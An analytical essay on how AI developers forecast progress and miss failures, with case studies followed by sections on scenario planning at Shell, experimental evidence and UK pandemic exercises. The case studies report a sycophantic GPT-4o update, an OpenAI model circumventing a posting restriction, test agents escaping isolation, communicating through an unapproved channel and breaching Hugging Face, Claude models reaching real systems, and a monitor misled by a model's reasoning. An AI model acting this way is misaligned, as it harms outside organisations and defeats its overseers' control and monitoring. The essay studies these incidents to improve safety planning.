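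The August sentence was also about the present, while the threshold covered the future too. If the speed-up was already close to two and the models were still improving, Anthropic had some reason to expect it to pass two soon. By early November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

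Nearly three months passed between the risk report and that decision. Some of the delay may have been honest caution, since the company thought its August estimate was probably too high.

### Did the plans use the forecasts?

AI progress can outpace a safety plan because the forecast was wrong, because the forecast was right but planners didn't base the plan on it, or because they did and still had too little time. Better forecasting helps only in the first case.

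Most of the wrong forecasts came from outside the AI developers, including one by the AI Futures Project in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that they hadn't expected more, because people at the labs had been saying openly that research was speeding up. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

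At Anthropic, the evidence points more to planners making too little use of a forecast. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Much of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence that had appeared since, and advised the company to report indicators that would give earlier notice.

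Others were asking for better measurement at about the same time. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on Anthropic to say how much it believed AI was speeding up its staff, and why. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning that the models did too well on them for the scores to show much further improvement.

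Anthropic's leaders expected AI to start building AI, and its business plan depended on this, but its published risk assessments had only weak ways of detecting when this began. The July threshold was a real improvement because it gave the expectation practical consequences. This judgment applies only to Anthropic. METR had no comparable access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind's safety plan at least treats acceleration as a live possibility.

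The case for too little time comes mainly from the company's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Two things convinced him that the industry must slow down: this acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

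He had not favoured slowing down earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, his objection was that he thought nobody could have made good use of the time, not that he expected slow progress. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

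If he is right, much of the safety research would have had to come late even with a perfect forecast in 2023, because researchers need nearly dangerous models to learn how dangerous ones behave. A doubled pace also leaves them less time to build safeguards once they have those models.

His argument is weaker for preparations that never depended on stronger models. Anthropic could have invited outside evaluators sooner. In 2024, it could also have designed a better staff survey or started carefully recording how long its experiments took. Those records would have given it a proper baseline by 2026, when the company and METR were both trying to work out how fast research used to go.

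Amodei still rejects a pause. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and acknowledged that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. No one knows yet whether developers have left themselves enough time, because none of them has built AI that can replace its researchers. Lifland and colleagues think the companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

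## Which AI failures fell outside the developers' plans?

A developer can forecast the pace of progress correctly and still be surprised by how a model fails. Since May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of four such surprises. Each company wrote about itself after the event, so hindsight and self-interest may have influenced what it reported, but the accounts are unusually specific about what staff knew beforehand.

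### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), before each update the company ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, had experienced staff chat with the model, and tried it on a small number of users. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned deliberate misuse. In effect, OpenAI assumed that an update was ready if it scored well, pleased users and gave no dangerous help to people who meant harm.

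OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and it made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model in training for a user's thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

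People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial on emotional reliance by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

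OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but its results were good, and OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The trial could hardly have shown whether the testers were right to worry, because people like flattery. If, to use invented figures, 10,000 people tried an update, 5,500 preferred it to the old version, and it encouraged ten to do something rash, the trial would look like a success, and some of those ten might have given the update a thumbs-up.

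It is hard to know how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease at the time. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt slightly uneasy about all of them, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

OpenAI said afterwards that its tests had not been broad or deep enough and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It also said it had been slow to recognise that many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

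### A model that kept trying

By spring 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry, and staff began using it internally. The existing pre-release tests suited models that worked in shorter stretches. Many of the usual controls on AI assistants apply to one action at a time, either blocking it or requiring the user's approval. These controls had worked well enough for earlier models, which stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction.

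OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model that often kept going when restrictions blocked it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted them there. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led towards an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

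OpenAI mentions nobody who had predicted these failures. The developers had built the model to be persistent, but apparently nobody had worked out how persistence would affect tests and controls designed for models that gave up. The company had at least allowed for being wrong. It had limited the model's use and monitored it, so it could find the failures, stop using the model, and turn the failures into new tests. The Israeli army had no comparable safeguard in 1973 in case its forecast was wrong.

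OpenAI described what it had missed in fairly general terms, saying that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. It restored limited access with a monitor that follows a whole session, and reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards in the several weeks since. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected other OpenAI models to a break-in at another company.

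### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks before it decides which safeguards they need. It ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. In July 2026, agents in internal testing went beyond their assigned limits and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

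The safeguards on released models did not cover these tests, and neither did much of OpenAI's monitoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The need to measure a model's full ability explains why the tests lacked safeguards that block every attack, but not why they lacked a monitor that alerts a person when the model leaves the exercise, since that would not spoil the measurement.

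OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the version available in early July might have done worse.

An internal team at OpenAI saw early signs in late May, when it noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after agents had disrupted an internal service, the company opened a security incident. The security team repaired the weaknesses it had found, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message channel or grasp what communication between agents implied. They seem to have treated the episode as an infrastructure fault, when it was also evidence about how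 the models behaved.

By then, OpenAI also knew that a persistent model might look for ways around a restriction. It had learned this by about the end of June, since it restored access to its long-running model several weeks before 20 July. It also knew from its records that 198 of the 898 tasks in the cyberattack test had never been solved by any of its models. The misconduct turned out to centre on these tasks, because the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

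Even after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI thought of itself as a possible victim. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Only an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to their own models.

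OpenAI later said that it had failed to extend its safeguards to all internal tests and had handled early warnings poorly, for which it has since written clearer rules. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that Forlini quotes, it wrote "could have". METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the story of the May warning depends on OpenAI's own account.

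### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic gives its Claude models exercises that require them to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built some of them. Anthropic believed that these exercises ran without internet access and told Claude so in the instructions. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

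These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. Each model worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise, and did not try to hide what it had done. But the incidents went unnoticed for longer. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Before the fourth incident was public, the office of US Rep. Casar had already complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

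No one at either company knew about the open connection, but Anthropic did know about the behaviour. It now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in its models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had already described milder forms of both in the documents it publishes with new models. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after earlier calling the practice unethical.

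Anthropic had also planned for dangers inside the company. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It was also expanding its monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

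Anthropic had a further warning while training Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying of the four incidents. It trained one version partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and a second version without those tasks. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. OpenAI had faced much the same choice with GPT-4o, when people enjoyed using the model and the evidence against it was weak.

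Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It also acknowledged its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never set a cyberattack exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

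Extending the existing monitors might not have been enough here. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. The filters on Anthropic's public products would have blocked the attack, but they would also have stopped the test from measuring anything.

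### A result that experts did not predict

Emergent misalignment was a surprise that came from research rather than from an accident at a company. In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then deceived people, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis when the subject was unrelated to code.

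The researchers varied the training data to find out why. The effect went away when they removed the flaws from the code, and mostly went away when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code, say for a class on computer security. Evans tentatively suggests that a model has learned from its original training data what kinds of people exist. Someone who secretly sabotages code but is honest and kind about everything else would be very odd, so the model adopts a generally bad character instead.

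The researchers asked people to predict the result before revealing it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that the people in this "little survey" did not expect the result, and that he knows of no theory that had predicted it. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reports that experts in a pre-registered survey, probably the same one, failed to predict it. Because people made their predictions before they knew the outcome, the survey avoids the hindsight bias that Fischhoff identified. So although it was small, it is better evidence of real surprise than anything in the companies' accounts.

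Later research has confirmed the effect but shown it to be less straightforward. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists six studies that found it, including one in which a model learned to cheat in realistic training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced it, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The researchers found that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

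A company can fail to apply an unexpected finding soon after it appears. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what its models would do without safeguards. His group's result was already public when these models turned out to be somewhat misaligned. Anthropic had not intended this and had been using the models in its research without realising it. Evans thinks that training a model to help with all kinds of bad activity probably gave it a somewhat bad disposition.

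### Did nobody imagine these failures, or did nobody use what they knew?

If nobody imagined a failure, the company needs better ways of imagining failures. These would add little if somebody did foresee the failure but the plan didn't account for it. In that case, the company needs to get what its people know into its tests and decisions.

Whether a failure fell outside the developers' plans depends a good deal on how one describes it. In broad terms, almost none of the failures at OpenAI or Anthropic were new. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, has been familiar for a decade. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR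 has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Some of those may have happened after July, but the general danger was well known.

Every failure is new if it is described in enough detail. Many agents that were supposed to work separately worked together against Hugging Face, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there expected this. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was also surprised and called it "an absolutely wild incident".

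A fairer question is whether anyone had described the danger precisely enough to change the plan. OpenAI had enough reason to monitor the cyberattack tests without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, because it knew that models sometimes cheat on hard tasks and that persistent models look for ways around restrictions. Anyone in the company's discussions of sycophancy could also have asked for a sycophancy test.

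By this standard, the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face incident were mainly failures to use existing knowledge. Anthropic's incidents were partly so, because the company knew about the faults in its models but not about the open connection. Developers seem not to have imagined the long-running model's behaviour, at least in any form that would have changed the tests, and they clearly had not imagined emergent misalignment.

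| Surprise | What the plan assumed | Warnings beforehand | Who had them | Unimagined or unused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good scores and happy users meant the update was ready | Discussions of sycophancy, research on emotional reliance, testers' unease | Researchers, testers and those who approved the launch | Unused |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Tests for shorter tasks would show how it behaved | Its designed persistence | Its developers | Mostly unimagined, but limited use contained the harm |
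| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Isolation would contain models with reduced safeguards | Signs in late May, the long-running model's failures, unsolved tasks | An internal team in May, but not the leaders of the July response | Mostly unused; cooperation between agents apparently unimagined |
| Anthropic's incidents, 2026 | The exercises had no internet access | Milder forms of both faults in earlier models | Anthropic's own researchers | Behaviour known but unused; open connection unknown |
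| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Narrow training would have narrow effects | None known | Nobody, as far as the survey shows | Unimagined |

A company may also deliberately leave a known danger out of its plan because it judges the risk small enough to accept. The GPT-4o launch comes closest to this, since OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts before going ahead. But both companies describe their unmonitored tests as gaps in coverage, and neither mentions anyone deciding to accept the risk.

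Anthropic had a similar gap with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A company that expects danger to begin at public release can easily overlook both contractors and test environments.

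But these companies receive so many warnings that it would be too harsh to count every ignored one as negligence. During a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it used to train its models. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. The team at OpenAI that noticed an agent misbehaving in late May may have been looking at one oddity among hundreds, much as Wohlstetter's codebreakers were in 1941. Even so, if someone had told the leaders of the July response about the misbehavior, they could have connected it to the disruption they were facing.

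## Do scenario exercises reveal hidden assumptions?

OpenAI and Anthropic have had some failures that nobody there had imagined in useful detail. The usual remedy is a scenario exercise, in which a group tests its plan against several different futures. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a survey in which 65% of companies expected to use the practice in 2011. Researchers have tested it much less often than companies have used it.

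### How an exercise works

In the invented example, engineers at a lab used a new model for months before anyone tested it. The lab could have run a scenario exercise beforehand. The facilitator first names who will use the results and what decision they face. Here, that might be the head of security, who has to decide when to test new models for skill at cyberattack. The group then writes down the default future that the current rule assumes, in which a model does no serious harm before its public release and its test scores show what it can do.

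Next the group picks uncertainties that could go either way and would affect the decision, such as how much access the model has inside the company and whether it behaves in tests as it does at work. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures, one of which is the default. Peter Schwartz popularised this two-by-two grid in an appendix to *The Art of the Long View*, according to *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018). The group writes each future as a story with causes and dates, then works out how the plan would go in it. If the model has wide internal access, the plan leaves the company's servers exposed to an untested model for months. The group can notice this gap even if nobody thinks that future is likely.

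Lang and Ramírez's procedure takes its uncertainties from the ghost scenario instead of from a general list of trends. Ramirez and colleagues describe how the British subsidiary of the insurer Unum did this in early 2025. Its strategy team drew assumptions from a recent survey in which executives had mostly extended current trends, and grouped these assumptions into 15 topics. The team then held a one-day workshop for staff from across the company, a public affairs consultancy and an executive who had recently helped lead a close competitor. Each group of participants received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale, and had to use them to build a plausible chain of events leading to 2040.

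The resulting futures tested assumptions about how AI will affect jobs and how far the government will intervene in the labour market, both of which matter a great deal to a company selling employee benefits. Executives then considered their strategic choices in the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

Fazer, the Finnish food company, began with what-if questions about its own results, such as a double-digit fall in sales volume. Nobody had to say what in the outside world might cause those results. When the team asked about the outside world instead, it built a scenario in which climate change badly damaged the crops Fazer buys and the countermeasures failed. Until then, managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

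Both exercises revealed hidden assumptions. But the account doesn't identify any decision at Fazer or Unum that changed as a result, and two of its four authors are managers at those companies.

### Shell before the oil shock

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell. *Scenario Building* (1996), a Darden School of Business teaching note, credits the method with helping Shell rise from seventh to second in its industry. The best-known account of Shell's scenario work is by Wack, who led much of it and wrote about it more than a decade later.

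Before Shell adopted scenarios, its long-range studies had already concluded that power in the oil market would shift from buyers to sellers, that almost no spare capacity would soon remain, and that Middle Eastern producers would have good reasons to limit their output. The planners' problem was that managers kept ordering tankers and refineries. The first scenarios, in 1971, put numbers on obvious uncertainties such as economic growth and oil taxes, and top managers could not use them.

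The planners then studied each exporting country. Indonesia could have spent far more than it earned, but it had too little oil to earn more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil and would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so none had a strong reason to keep raising output to meet demand.

In September 1972, Shell's planners showed top managers two families of futures. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the B family, there was enough oil, as Shell's plans assumed. The planners spelled out what the B family would require. One version required ten years of slow economic growth, just as a boom was beginning. Another required what they called three miracles. Explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once, producing countries would have to drain their reserves willingly in exchange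 for money that inflation was eroding, and there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were four regions and the finds were independent, the chance that all four would succeed would be below 1% (0.3^4).

Listing what had to go right for the existing plan to work was probably the most useful part of the exercise. A manager can dismiss a forecast of crisis as one opinion among several, but such a list is harder to dismiss. Similarly, if a safety plan relies on four independent assumptions, each 85% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 52%.

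Top managers were impressed enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies. Over the following months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. For 1973 the planners therefore dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain, leaving only its timing and size open. They warned refiners and marketers that their industry was about to become low-growth. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret having prepared too early. The oil embargo that began in October 1973 convinced any managers who still doubted.

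### How much credit the scenarios deserve

Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, gives a less flattering account. He became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and later went through its scenario books. The highest oil price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, and says the actual rise was in line with that. Shell's planners correctly anticipated a price rise but greatly underestimated its size, even in their most extreme scenario.

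The timing is also in doubt. Wack places "the rapids", the planners' name for the turbulence ahead, in the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson says it first appeared in an October 1974 report, a year after the embargo. Wilkinson and Kupers list six scenarios from January 1973 and two more, about an energy shortage, nine months later, which would be close to the embargo. Managers therefore had a year's notice at best, while Wack estimated that bringing a new oil facility into service took five years. They had time to cancel or postpone orders but not to rebuild the company.

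Wack's main claims are more modest than the legend. He says the scenarios led Shell to prepare for a deeper slump and to give its national companies more freedom to respond to the shock in their own way. This is plausible, though he doesn't show that rivals did worse because they lacked scenarios. It was also possible to foresee the problem without them. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, mentions a BP study from around 1967 that predicted OPEC, the exporters' organisation, would constrain supply.

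One decision that people at Shell did trace to the scenarios went badly. A 1971 scenario had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the energy market. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that his colleagues' work had led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which had a new type of reactor, and in 1981 it gave up its share after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. The exercise questioned the assumption that oil would keep growing, but it also made another untested future look like an opportunity.

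Later lists of scenario planning's successes are hard to weigh. A profile of Wack in strategy+business credits the method with alerting Shell's directors to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. But by 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios, most with at least two futures, so some were bound to resemble later events. Shell's archives from the 1970s also contain almost nothing about how burning fossil fuels affects the climate, though assumptions about those effects were arguably the most important ones an oil company could have examined.

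*Ghost in a Shell* suggests one reason such exercises can have gaps. Shell also used its scenarios to influence governments and improve the public image of oil companies, and some later work looked for ways to calm local opposition to drilling. A company that wants its scenarios to persuade outsiders has a motive to leave out futures that would embarrass it. An AI developer that publishes scenarios would have the same motive.

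Even at Shell, top management came to largely ignore the scenarios during the 1980s, and the practice was nearly shut down at least three times. One explanation is that planners had stopped listening to executives' concerns. A later head of the team spent his first six months conducting more than 100 interviews with executives, each lasting three or four hours.

### What experiments have measured

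Experiments can separate the effect of an exercise from the luck and talent of the company that runs it. Paul Schoemaker reported some of the first in 1993, with business students as subjects. Two of them concerned confidence ranges, such as being 90% sure that oil will cost between $60 and $80 a barrel next year. People usually make such ranges too narrow, and scenarios can help widen them.

Schoemaker's explanation relies on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story more likely than a less specific one that includes it. For example, a price rise caused by a war can't be more likely than a price rise from any cause, but people often judge it to be. People therefore believe a vivid account of an unfamiliar future more than they should, which offsets their excessive confidence in the future they already expect. If this is right, scenarios work by setting one bias against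 another, and a well-told story about a silly future might reduce people's confidence as effectively as one about a serious future. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) also experimented with students but reported the opposite effect on confidence.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same facts as a gain or as a loss. For example, a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs sounds better than one that loses 400 of them. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than conventional planning tools did.

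Experiments with practitioners are more informative than those with students, who have no career invested in a particular future. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, ran three experiments with experts in the field. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall, but they liked an investment better after a scenario in which it proved useful and less after one in which it didn't. They also tended to prefer more flexible options afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, which appears to summarise the same research, adds that executives' choices often changed dramatically.

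This result gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the scenarios. If people's judgments follow the futures they have just worked through, a facilitator who omits the scenario in which the plan fails will leave everyone content with it. The executives' confidence is also a reason for caution, because they were apparently as sure of their new choices as they had been of their old ones.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closest to testing what happens when a default future fails. Players in a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had worked for them. Working through multiple scenarios helped them switch, mainly because it built their belief in a new strategy. How much this helped depended on how well they had been doing before.

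The evidence from real companies is weaker. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants at four companies relied more on intuition after scenario planning. It is unclear whether that is an improvement. Chermack and colleagues point out that expert intuition, which comes from repeated experience of similar situations, can reinforce business-as-usual thinking.

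Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, who found that formal foresight work helped companies notice and interpret change. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) compared companies' foresight practices in 2008 with their performance in 2015 and found that the better-prepared companies had done better. Because they measured the practices first, managers could not adjust their descriptions of 2008 to fit later success. But well-run companies may be more likely both to pay for foresight and to make money, and foresight work includes much besides scenarios.

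The experiments mostly measured confidence, bias and choices. They give little direct evidence about whether people discovered assumptions they had not known they held, or whether their organisations later avoided a surprise. Spaniol and Rowland observe that for more than a decade scholars responded to complaints about the field's weak theory and chaotic methods by adding more theories and more ways to classify methods. They argue that if the complaints are justified, the field needs far more empirical work to choose between them.

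### Rejection and box-ticking

An exercise can expose an assumption and still fail, as happened at first when leaders at the Johnson Space Center rejected the futures their own planning team had prepared. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe a similar failure they witnessed as facilitators. The top team of a private company found its scenarios, all fairly bleak, so stressful that it avoided the decision altogether, and the chief executive's behaviour made this worse. The team had seen the problem with its strategy, but none of the scenarios offered a way out. This fits the simulation result, in which scenarios helped people to change course by giving them something new to believe in.

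Companies can also carry out the exercise without letting it affect their decisions. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of 24 large Australian companies that reported on climate scenarios. Most gave few details of how they had built their scenarios or how the results had affected strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment or risk management. The companies used such different temperature assumptions and data that investors could hardly compare their reports, which allowed a company to pick futures in which it looked safe. A law requiring AI developers to publish scenario exercises could easily produce the same kind of document.

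### Rehearsing the wrong pandemic

Britain's pandemic preparations are a stronger counterexample, because officials took exercises seriously but the exercises didn't test the central assumption. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's planning and exercises had centred on influenza.

Influenza was reasonable to fear because it had caused the worst pandemic of the twentieth century and spreads so quickly that tracing each patient's contacts soon becomes hopeless. Britain's 2011 strategy therefore concentrated on coping with a virus that had already spread, and paid little attention to stopping one. In 2016, hundreds of officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. They practised managing overwhelmed hospitals and large numbers of deaths. Because the scenario began several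 weeks into the outbreak, when the virus had already spread, they had no occasion to ask whether the country could have prevented this with mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

Cygnus usefully showed that Britain was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic, though officials then failed to act on many of its lessons. But each such exercise also made influenza more familiar and gave people more practice in the existing strategy. Officials could imagine an alternative, since they rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in 2016 in a smaller exercise called Alice. Influenza nevertheless remained the basis for planning.

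Unlike a scenario exercise, a rehearsal takes the future as given and tests how well people perform in it. An AI company might practise every quarter for a stranger misusing its public chatbot, and get steadily better at it, while overlooking its own agents working unmonitored on the internal network.

### Scenario exercises about AI

No frontier lab appears to have published an account of testing its safety framework in a full scenario exercise, though labs may well do this privately. The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's 2023 set of three scenarios for how hard AI safety will turn out to be. Convergence Analysis, a research group, notes that these vary only the difficulty of safety. It suggests combining them with three possibilities for when AGI arrives: in about five years, in about twenty, or not in the foreseeable future. That gives nine futures, and some differences appear only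 when the two variables are combined. For instance, if safety is moderately hard, a research programme that needs ten years succeeds if AGI is twenty years away but comes too late if it is five years away.

Shell's experience suggests another weakness in Anthropic's scenarios. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually offered two. They also avoided sorting futures into good and bad. The names of Anthropic's scenarios run from optimistic to pessimistic, which encourages people to treat the middle one as the best guess and to sort the futures into good and bad, although there is no evidence that its staff have done either.

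*The future of AI* is a larger effort that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote for policymakers. The think tank's staff worked on it from August 2024 to April 2025, with comments from an independent group of experts. They listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, such as a public backlash or a chip shortage, and kept nine. Treating each of the nine as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations (2^9). The team removed those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and ended with five scenarios, each with two endings.

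Ruling out combinations can reintroduce assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations decided that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI had already automated AI research. This rule eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet governments might start racing because they *expect* automated research, just as an expectation was enough for Anthropic to meet its own threshold.

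The team was unsure whether a leading company would find a way to carry on if it crossed a threshold in its own safety framework without the required safeguards. Ten months after the team finished, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause in that situation. The team had identified the right question but had set it aside, so it was not among the nine used to generate the scenarios.

Scenarios about AI also go out of date quickly. In "Plateau", progress flattens by late 2026 because developers run short of good data. By then, progress at Anthropic was speeding up. The centre never offered "Plateau" as a forecast, but a company testing its plans today would learn little from that version.

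The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a narrower test, in which anyone who recommends a policy writes out a plausible sequence of events where the policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. Someone who wants America to "beat China" to AGI, for example, has to say what America would do with its lead before China caught up.

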